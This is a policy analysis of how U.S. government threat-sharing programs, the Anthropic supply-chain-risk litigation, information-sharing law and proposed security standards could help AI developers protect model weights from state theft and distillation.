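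Research methods are harder to split up than missile parts. The missile program could fix the shape of the connector before anybody designed the fin, but a team with a new way to train a model often can't tell whether it works without knowing what data and settings the other teams are using. Eight teams form 28 possible pairs, any of which may produce a useful discovery. A rule that lets each team see only its own results would hide some of those discoveries and lead people to repeat experiments that others know have failed. Someone also has to be able to look at everything when a training run goes wrong.

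In 1943, the leaders of the Manhattan Project disagreed about how much its scientists should know. General Leslie Groves wanted each scientist to know only what his own job required. Robert Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly meeting at Los Alamos where the scientific staff could discuss the whole problem, because he thought they would solve it faster. The staff, which included many foreign-born physicists, built the bomb in little more than two years. It also included spies. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was born in Germany and came with the British team, and Groves had accepted Britain's assurance that he was safe. Another, Theodore Hall, was born in New York.

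There is less evidence about AI. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks in June 2026, but the company appears not to have published how this affected its research. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes an executive who expected such restrictions to "slow patching" and "fracture teams", which is plausible but was only a prediction.

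A developer can keep its research fairly open and still receive warnings. The fifteen cleared engineers need to understand the accounts, servers and network limits, and they can close an account without knowing how the next model is trained. They would be much less help if the warning concerned training methods. If the NSA discovered that a foreign service had obtained part of an unpublished training technique, only the researchers who worked on it could identify the meeting, document or person it came from, and many of them would not be citizens.

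## What a company must accept to be let in

The actuator firm could join the Pentagon's exchange because it had missile drawings on its computers. The analogy's fifth premise is that AI developers can also meet the conditions for joining and will think the help is worth what the government wants in return.

### Who may join the exchange

In 2012, the Pentagon limited the voluntary program to contractors that were cleared to hold classified information and could store it safely, about 2,650 companies. In 2015 it opened the program to all cleared contractors, of which there were about 12,000 by 2022. Companies without a clearance kept applying. Of the 266 applications in 2022, about 120 (45 percent) came from ineligible companies, up from 8 applications in 2016.

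Since April 11, 2024, a defense contractor has qualified if it owns or operates an unclassified information system that processes, stores or transmits covered defense information. To join, it must also sign the Framework Agreement, which it sees only after the Pentagon verifies its eligibility. It needs a clearance only to receive classified warnings. The Pentagon estimated that the change would make another 68,000 contractors eligible, for a total of 80,000, and that about a tenth of them would apply. Kalka counts 1,300 members, still far short of a tenth.

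According to the amendment to the Code of Federal Regulations, a commenter objected that the test would exclude companies that give the military operationally critical support, such as airlift, if they hold no covered defense information. The Pentagon kept the test and said it would refer ineligible applicants to other agencies. An AI developer therefore probably can't join on the basis of its importance alone.

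### Three developers at the door

A developer may not be let in just because it has a contract to sell the Pentagon access to a model. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. But Anthropic only supplied the model to the department or to a prime contractor, and could not see what military users typed into it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Any controlled documents those users pasted in would have been on someone else's system. Unless Anthropic's own unclassified computers also held such documents, it may have failed the test for unclassified warnings despite its clearance.

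A developer with no Pentagon contract can't join the exchange, and it can't use the NSA's four services unless it has access to non-public Pentagon information. Its only way in is section 4(c) of NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, which refers to "willing" companies and does not mention contracts. The stated mission of the NSA center that would do the work mostly covers government and defense systems, but a president can give an agency a new task if existing law allows it. The memorandum also states that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a willing developer that the agencies ignored could not use it to demand admission.

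Suppose a developer keeps its military work on a separate network, where forty employees analyze a controlled Army data set. The company qualifies because it owns a covered system. It needs permission to share warnings outside the company, but its own security team can presumably use them to protect the weights. The duty to report covers only the military network. If the forty employees work for a separate subsidiary, they may need permission even to tell the parent company about a warning.

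| Developer | Voluntary exchange | NSA's services | Duty to report stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells model access but holds no covered defense information | Probably not | Yes | Normally none |
| Has no Pentagon contract | No | Usually not | None |
| Keeps military data on a separate network | Yes | Yes | Only if the theft also affects that network or the military data |

A developer could qualify most easily by taking a small contract that put one controlled data set on one server. It would then receive the warnings without having to report anything about its weights. Eligibility therefore has little to do with which developers need help.

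### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon mainly over what the military could do with its model. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

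On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later observed that using the Act would mean the company was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with designating it a supply-chain risk.

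Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3.

The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change Claude's behavior during a military operation. He cited Anthropic's contract demands, its statements to the press, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation. Press reports in the court record link this episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not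 object to that use.

Michael was therefore worried about what Anthropic might do to its own product, which is a different problem from a foreign government stealing it. But the Pentagon later said it was also concerned about Anthropic staff with ties to China.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under the 2018 law.

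In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand, and had not shown that the company met the definition in section 3252. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hidden. Anthropic had no way to access a model once the Pentagon was running it. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

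On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. In his view, the lack of a remote off switch did not settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law targeted deceptive acts and did not cover a company that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

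The rulings are compatible because the laws define the risk differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin ruled against the wider measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

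Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on. No decision on the request appears to be public.

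It is also unclear what contracts Anthropic still has. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company. But the government argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and Lin attributed that to her own injunction. A company without a defense contract can't belong to the exchange, so a dispute over autonomous weapons could end a developer's access to warnings about hackers. Nothing public shows whether Anthropic ever belonged to the exchange or lost any warnings.

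### The NSA keeps using Claude

The NSA is part of the Department of War, yet it has continued to use Anthropic's models. Defense One, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the agency has exceptions that allow this and is trying out versions of Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the models find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

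A controlled experiment is safer than building a model into systems that troops depend on in combat, as a defender of the designation could point out. But finding weaknesses in Chinese networks is among the most sensitive things the NSA does. If the NSA can trust Anthropic's model for that work, it can probably trust Anthropic's security team with a warning that someone is trying to steal the model.

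### Section 3(b) and its exceptions

Section 3(b) of NSPM-11, which was signed three months after the designation, directs agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, and it also covers subcontracts. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or secretly change the troops' AI. Officials could apply Section 3(b) to a developer that keeps insisting on limits like Anthropic's, though refusing a contract term is different from being able to switch a model off.

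Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where a relationship is necessary for national security. The grounds include operational needs, testing and "threat intelligence sharing". The agency head must report each exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days, and can't delegate this.

The exception for threat sharing is welcome, but it may not help the developer much, because the wording leaves open which way the intelligence flows. An agency could keep a contract so that Anthropic could report Russian hackers using Claude, yet tell Anthropic nothing about hackers trying to steal its weights. Officials may also prefer not to request an exception, since they must justify it to the White House.

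A one-year limit is short for this purpose. The hackers in CISA's case stayed inside a defense organization for a year, and Su Bin's conspiracy lasted more than five years. However, section 3(b) applies to contracts, and a partnership under section 4(c) doesn't require one, so on a literal reading it could continue past one year without an exception.

### Whether protection should depend on being an acceptable supplier

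Officials have some reason to connect the two. An official who considers a company hostile will hesitate to risk exposing an intelligence source by sharing secrets with it. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) was the only group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company can't expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

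This is a reasonable principle for buying AI, but a warning about a theft isn't a benefit of being embedded in military systems. The warning also helps the government, because a foreign intelligence service that stole Claude's weights would not observe Anthropic's two restrictions. It could use the model for anything, after the Pentagon had refused to buy it because the restrictions ruled out some lawful uses.

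The government can also trust a company to keep secrets while disagreeing with it about how its product should be used. The Pentagon did so when it granted Anthropic's Top Secret clearance while both restrictions were in force.

Withholding warnings would put little pressure on a developer, though some officials might want to try it. Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and it still refused the Pentagon's terms. A company willing to risk that much revenue would be very unlikely to give in to keep a feed of malicious domain names. But losing the warnings would make the company's model weights less safe, and other developers might conclude that they should not criticize the Pentagon in public. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members already feared similar treatment.

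It would be better if disputes over how AI models are used affected only what the Pentagon buys. How a developer handles secrets should determine which classified information it receives, and unclassified warnings should go to any developer that a state attacker is trying to steal from.

### The NSA as protector, tester and user

The partnerships in section 4(c) would make the NSA a protector of AI developers, in addition to two roles it already has. An executive order of June 2, 2026, directed national security agencies to create classified tests of AI systems' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which systems are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", in consultation with CISA, the National Cyber Director's office and others. A developer may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The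 order forbids a mandatory licensing system, and the White House has told developers that the program will not include open-weight models, which anyone can download.

The NSA is also a customer. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August.

Combining these roles has some advantages. An agency that has just found that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks knows how serious the model's theft would be, and can ask its own spies to look for foreign interest in it. The NSA also has its own reason to keep these models from foreign governments, because it uses them against foreign networks.

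The roles can also conflict. Suppose that in the third week of testing, a developer finds an intruder on a server next to the ones that hold its new model. It wants the NSA's help immediately, but the NSA is also assessing the model, and news of an intruder might lead officials to ask for a delay. They couldn't use the June 2 order to block the release, but the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic that month showed that the government has other ways to restrict a model. The developer may decide to say nothing until the product is out, and by then the intruder may have finished.

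If the NSA learns how a developer monitors its network, it also learns how to avoid that monitoring, which is useful to an agency that breaks into networks. Developers have a particular reason to worry about this. Google would be one of the first companies to receive the NSA's help, and in October 2013 *The Washington Post* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart had secretly tapped the links between Google's data centers abroad.

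Testing may create a further risk, depending on what Kosiba meant by "access." The NSA could use a model on the developer's servers, or it could run a copy in a government facility. The second arrangement would add another copy of the weights to guard, at a site the developer can't directly monitor.

Contractors have a partial safeguard because they send their mandatory reports to DC3, the forensic center, rather than the NSA. But the Pentagon may use the reports for any lawful government purpose, so the information could still reach the NSA. A developer wanting a stronger guarantee would have to negotiate written limits on what the NSA's testers and spies could learn from its reports.

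### Why a developer might keep quiet

A developer that reports an intrusion takes most of the risk, while its rivals get most of the benefit. Suppose a warning would save each of four other developers $2 million, but the developer that sends it faces a 3 percent chance that the news leaks and costs it $100 million in lost customers and lawsuits. The others gain $8 million in total and the sender expects to lose $3 million, so the sender is better off keeping quiet even though reporting would benefit the group as a whole.

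Anonymity would protect AI developers less than it protects contractors. DCISE can hide a firm among more than 1,300 members. In an exchange of five developers, each recipient of a report could rule itself out, leaving only four possible senders. A detail such as the type of chip in the affected servers might narrow the list further.

Companies also have to worry about regulators. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report a theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury, so most thefts would not have to be reported under that provision. A publicly traded company such as Google's parent, Alphabet, must disclose a cyberattack to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to them. Asking the NSA for urgent help will make it harder for a company to argue that the attack was not material. The Attorney General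 can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress tried to reduce these risks with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Nobody can sue a company for sharing an indicator if the company follows the Act's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information. Agencies generally may not use what a company shares to regulate its lawful activities. Competitors can also exchange indicators for security purposes without breaking antitrust law.

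The Act protects a company from lawsuits over sharing information about a break-in, but customers whose data the hackers took can still sue over the break-in itself. To be protected, a report to the government generally has to go through the Department of Homeland Security's system. Congress let the president designate another agency to run a second system, but excluded the Pentagon and the NSA.

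A developer that sent a warning straight to the NSA's center might therefore lack the protection it would have had if it sent the same warning through CISA. Congress separately protects cleared contractors, and those that provide operationally critical support, from lawsuits over reports the Pentagon requires them to make. An AI developer without a defense contract doesn't have that protection.

The Act covers distillation less clearly than hacking. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. The resellers' use of false names and stolen credit cards probably goes beyond that, but a distiller who paid honestly for one account might only be violating the terms. The Act also does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists or organize a boycott. A list of fraudulent accounts is not quite a customer list, but OpenAI's lawyers would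 want to consider the difference before the company sent one to Anthropic.

All this protection is temporary. It lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). A stopgap law now keeps it in force only until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Major business groups want Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defense bill, but a standoff has lasted more than a year (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

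If the Act lapses again, it will still protect what companies shared earlier, but not what they share afterward. They could fall back on a 2014 Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission statement that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, but the statement doesn't give them immunity. A lawyer drafting a section 4(c) partnership this week can't tell whether the Act will cover the first warning sent under that partnership.

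### The case for a contract

The government can argue that a contract would solve much of this problem. The actuator firm reports its intrusion because its contract requires it to, and its competitors have signed the same clause, so none of them gains an advantage by keeping quiet. The Pentagon also has less need to rely on the company's goodwill because it knows what to expect, including preserved copies of the affected machines and a network that is supposed to meet a federal standard.

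A contractor may also have to pay if it breaks its promises. In May 2025, Raytheon and Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements on Pentagon contracts. A developer in a voluntary partnership could ignore a warning or hide a theft and lose little more than its place in the partnership.

This is a good argument for binding duties, but an ordinary defense contract would not impose the ones that matter most here. The 72-hour rule applies to covered defense information and critical military support. The Pentagon would have to add a term requiring developers to report stolen weights. It has the bargaining power to ask for one, at least from developers that want its business. But the term it was prepared to break with Anthropic over governed how it could use the model.

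The argument is weaker on trust. Anthropic had a contract, a clearance and two years of good reviews from its government customers, but three days after Hegseth's ultimatum, the president called it a danger to national security. If one contract covers both the sale of a model and the warnings about its theft, the developer can lose both in a single dispute.

The duties could instead be in a separate agreement that covers only security and stays in force if the sale falls through. The contractors' Framework Agreement is already separate in one respect, since it sets rules for exchanging threat information and isn't a purchase contract. But only companies that already do defense work can sign it.

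## Modified and rival arrangements judged by the same tests

An AI developer that can't join the contractors' exchange may still get help from other arrangements that officials, companies and researchers have set up or proposed. Some add to the contractor model, and others would replace warnings with required security measures.

### What NSPM-11 adds to warnings

The package in section 4(c) of NSPM-11 most closely resembles the contractor model. Four national security officials would arrange help for willing developers on the president's authority, though nobody has announced a partnership. Besides warnings, the package includes red-team exercises, joint research, help with vetting staff and better security for data centers. All of these can help against an attacker who leaves no trace that another company could search for.

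The case for red-team exercises is particularly strong. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), points out that some government testers use classified reports to imitate Chinese or Russian hackers. Government tests also last longer. CISA testers spent eight months on one federal agency's network, while a commercial test usually takes two or three.

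These exercises also avoid part of the clearance problem, because the testers can give the developer a list of weaknesses without sharing the intelligence. The eleven engineers who couldn't read the NSA's warning about an administrator's account could fix the same weakness after a red team had broken in through it.

But government red teams are short of staff, and CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025. Mitch and colleagues also expect some developers to hesitate, because testers might see trade secrets or find weaknesses that lead to more government scrutiny. They suggest starting with exercises in which testers work openly with the developer's defenders.

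Joint research would take longer to produce results. One candidate is confidential computing, which isolates data such as model weights in a protected part of a chip while the model is running. Mitch and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had used it at the scale of frontier training. The government could help pay for a large trial, and for trials of hardware that limits how fast weights can leave a data center.

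### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, already runs an exchange among developers. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have all signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models.

This arrangement is well suited to countering distillation. The resellers that distillers rely on use several developers at once, and three of the Forum's members are also large cloud providers, which can see traffic that Anthropic and OpenAI can't. But xAI is not a member, so a distiller blocked by Anthropic could move to xAI, which wouldn't have received the warning.

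The Forum can share only what its members notice about a foreign intelligence service or learn from others. CSET has suggested that the Forum also act as a point of contact for national security agencies, which could add what they know from spying.

The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June 2026 that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share. They also want to know when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. He would rather strengthen existing channels than create new institutions, because companies already trust those channels.

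### The proposed AI sharing center

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 nevertheless called for a new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). Many industries have an ISAC, through which member companies exchange threat information. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned the task of creating the AI center to the National Cyber Director's office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

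In February 2026 CISA's Nick Andersen said that a draft memo on the center was going through the agencies and that there was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes him describing an "ongoing policy dialogue". The center does not appear to have opened since.

The center's stated purpose is to spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies. Those threats would include AI-written malware and flaws in AI models, so protecting developers' weights would be at most one of its jobs. A broad membership could still help developers if it included the chipmakers, data centers and vendors they depend on. Mitch and colleagues propose a separate organization for those suppliers.

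*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, by the information technology industry's own center, IT-ISAC, argues against creating a new one. Mitch and colleagues also mention a possible special group for AI developers inside IT-ISAC, and would support a new body only if developers clearly wanted one. They cite a 2019 survey of organizations that use threat intelligence, in which only 17 percent of respondents called such centers their main source.

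Sharing through a new center would also depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CNAS, 2026), and that law may lapse on December 11.

### One federal contact point

An employee who discovers a foreign intruder at an AI developer may not know whether to call the FBI, CISA, the NSA or the Commerce Department. Experts interviewed by Mitch and colleagues said that the number of agencies was confusing and that the information the government sent was sometimes irrelevant. One said that agencies sent too many technical details, which companies could often find on their own, and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to protect.

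The study recommends a single lead agency and gives the example of a phishing campaign against AI developers. Intelligence agencies write a tear-line, and the lead agency sends it to every developer. The developers search their records and report back even if they find nothing. The lead agency then removes the developers' names from the responses, shares the results with the intelligence agencies, and gives more details to the developers that found a match.

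Reports from developers who found nothing are useful too. If four developers find nothing and one finds the phishing emails, the hackers are probably interested in that company in particular. No agency is responsible for handling these reports yet. According to the study, CISA or the NSA may suit the job better than the Commerce Department's AI center, which evaluates models.

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes a more ambitious version, an AI Threat Fusion Center where government and company staff with clearances would work together. She cites a similar call by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". Her main concern is that someone will use AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but companies would also send the center evidence that foreigners were targeting them.

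Hersman's terms address some of the conflicts created when the NSA protects, tests and uses the same model. Agencies could not punish a company through regulation or law enforcement based on what it shared, companies would have some protection from liability, and both sides would help govern the center. She accepts that few company staff would have clearances and that the others would depend on tear-lines. She regards NSPM-11's partnerships as ad hoc arrangements and thinks agencies could include her center among them.

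### The Accord, the task force and CISA's absence

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does much less about theft. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino, the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and put independent board members in charge of oversight.

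The controls are supposed to stop models from hacking into other people's systems, but Mascellino reports no commitment to stop foreign governments from stealing the models. The companies could also ask their auditors to check the security of the weights, and they could discuss it at the regular meetings they agreed to hold on standards. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

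The Super Intelligence Force, the coordinating task force that Trump announced in October, has not publicly offered developers any help against theft. On November 12 it discussed standards for developers and ways to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Those reports would describe what attackers did with AI, but may not include how they obtained it.

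A separate coordination group began work in July. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that AI developers and providers of essential services use it to share software flaws that AI has found. A developer benefits if one of those flaws is in a program it also uses, but the group's purpose is to protect hospitals, banks and power grids.

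CISA has had no visible part in the task force. Experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) think this could hurt the group's work with infrastructure operators. Developers might also lose the protection of the 2015 law if they reported to the task force instead of through the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

CISA also runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which removes names from companies' voluntary reports, passes the useful parts to others, and has held exercises with AI companies. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CISA created another framework in July for cooperation with infrastructure companies. If the task force builds its own channels, developers will have even more places to contact.

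The loss would be smaller for secret intelligence, since most of that comes from the NSA and other spy agencies. In February, CISA was also trying to refill what Cybersecurity Dive called its depleted ranks, so it might not have been able to do much more.

Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a proposal, made in a report, for the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as lead agency. CISA already tests infrastructure companies' defenses for free, so the designation could give developers some of what contractors get without requiring a defense contract.

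### RAND's four models

All these arrangements leave developers free to do nothing. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American systems for making companies follow security rules, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then described three possible systems for AI developers and a fourth option based on voluntary cooperation. None of the three systems exists, and the ratings are the researchers' own.

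| Model | Authority | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced standards | A new law | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Government purchasing rules | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Members' agreement | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light to moderate |
| Self-regulation with closer government collaboration | None needed for most of it | Low | Low | Light |

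**Enforced standards** would apply to developers according to how much computing they used to train a model. Those that used more than 10^26 operations would have to protect their weights against states and undergo regular audits and break-in tests by government teams. Every covered developer would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours. The actuator firm has the same deadline, but the developers' duty would cover stolen weights.

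The regulator could halt training or impose fines. In the study's example, the fine for a critical violation starts at $10 million and grows by $5 million a day, up to 2 percent of annual revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would reach its $400 million limit after 78 days. Since a large developer might be able to afford that, the power to halt training is probably the stronger threat.

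The study favors this model if officials believe AI could cause catastrophic harm, because it reaches every high-risk developer and has the best chance of enforcing protection against states. The model's disadvantages are high costs, a possible shortage of government experts, and what the study calls a "checklist mentality", in which companies do only what the rules demand.

**Authorization for federal use** would extend FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government agencies. An independent assessor would test the developer, and the government could withdraw approval. Officials could introduce this fairly quickly without a new law, and a developer that found it too costly could stay out. But it would not cover developers that don't sell to the government, and very strict rules might lead others to stop selling.

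The study's sample levels show how hard it would be to set the rules. A model that handles Secret or Top Secret data would need the equivalent of SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unachievable, and the *Financial Times* reported this month that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. If officials applied the sample levels literally, they couldn't approve any leading model for secret work, including the Anthropic models that the NSA already uses.

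**Industry certification** would make a consortium of developers responsible for the rules. Outside auditors would check each member, and the consortium would publish the results and could expel a company that failed. Developers understand their own systems, so they might choose cost-effective measures and update them quickly, but they would also have reason to keep the rules lenient. According to the study, the industry bodies it examined depend on government-authorized powers to enforce their standards, which the AI industry's groups don't have.

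**Self-regulation with closer government collaboration** would roughly describe the combination of NSPM-11's package, the Forum, the proposed sharing center and a single contact point. It imposes almost no burden and can start with willing developers. But it would improve security only in selected areas, and a developer with weak defenses could stay out. According to the study, a security team may also miss an important warning if it receives more information than it can read.

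### The arrangements compared

The table judges each arrangement as its supporters describe it, using questions based on the five premises:

- **Assets:** Does it help protect weights and methods that the government doesn't own?
- **Attackers:** Does it address both state hackers and distillers?
- **Traces:** Does it help against an attacker who reuses nothing?
- **Staff:** Can people without clearances use most of it?
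- **Terms:** Can a developer join without selling to the government, on conditions it would probably accept?

| Arrangement | Assets | Attackers | Traces | Staff | Terms | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor model, unchanged | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| NSPM-11 package | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
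| AI sharing center | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Single federal contact point | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Enforced standards | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Compulsory | Partly |
| Authorization for federal use | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Industry certification | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

NSPM-11's "yes" on the traces test depends on red-team exercises, joint research and data-center security, which agencies may leave out. A partnership that shared only indicators would do no better than the contractor model against an attacker who reused nothing.

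The three systems of security rules are rated only "partly" on the attackers test because distillers don't need to break in. A developer can guard its weights perfectly and still sell millions of answers to a reseller with stolen credit cards. Lawmakers could add customer identity checks to any of these systems, but the study's plans focus on protecting the models.

It's hard to judge how well enforced standards would stop insiders, because rules can require records and second approvals but can't ensure that anyone checks them carefully. Under the study's proposal, developers would examine their personnel practices, and employees who report violations would be protected. SL3 is also meant to stop insiders. But Google's monitoring missed most of what Linwei Ding took.

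A single contact point could in principle warn a developer that a foreign service was recruiting one of its employees. It still gets a "no" for insiders because Hersman wants her center to be separate from law enforcement. That separation would make companies more willing to talk, but a developer that suspected a spy on its staff would still have to go to the FBI. The sharing center's terms are unclear because no membership rules seem to be public.

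### Whether to require security measures

The best argument for mandatory standards is that a developer bears only part of the harm a theft would cause. Suppose a set of security measures costs $200 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a successful theft from 10 percent to 5 percent. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the measures save it an average of $50 million a year, so it has no financial reason to buy them. If the theft would cost everyone else $20 billion, the measures are worth another $1 billion a year to the public.

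These invented numbers also show when sharing might be enough. If a classified briefing convinced the developer that the chance of theft was 50 percent, and the measures would still halve it, they would save the company $250 million a year, giving it a reason to buy them voluntarily. But a list of malicious domains is neither alarming nor credible enough to have that effect.

Competition strengthens the argument for a law. A developer that isolates its research network may fall behind a rival that doesn't, whereas a legal requirement would slow every American developer to a similar extent. It wouldn't slow Chinese developers, which is one reason companies may resist it. But weak security also helps those developers if they can obtain a stolen model.

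Members of both parties support compulsory rules. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration in October to mandate safety standards and independent testing. Two weeks earlier, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry, according to Starks.

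Opponents of mandatory standards can answer that attackers change their methods faster than regulators change rules. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's second, third and fourth security levels with five existing sets of standards. They found no detailed standard for several important measures, including monitoring how staff and software interact with the weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would probably write the missing standards, works slowly because it consults widely. It is trying to publish preliminary drafts sooner, but a rushed standard could commit everyone to a poor method.

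This objection applies to some rules more than others. A list of malware to look for may be out of date within days, but a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, or that a research cluster may send out only a limited amount of data a day, remains useful when hackers find a new software flaw. The study also proposes writing its most demanding rules as results to achieve, so that developers could change their methods without waiting for a new regulation.

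The burden on smaller firms is a more serious objection. Many defense businesses with fewer than 50 employees say the Pentagon's security rules are a significant barrier, and some have given up defense work. The study's sample plan for AI might repeat the problem because its middle tier starts at 10^23 training operations. That much training costs about $140,000 on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. At the same rates, training at the top tier's threshold costs about $140 million.

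Even developers in the lowest tier would have to certify that they met baseline rules, which the study suggests could resemble SL3. A start-up that had spent a few thousand dollars on training might therefore have to certify a level of security that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly haven't quite reached.

Congress could avoid most of this by applying the law only above 10^26 training operations, but that limit would soon become outdated. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a developer could match a model at the threshold with a tenth of the computing power after about 27 months, for roughly $14 million. Officials would then have to lower the limit and regulate smaller firms, or replace it with tests of what each model can do.
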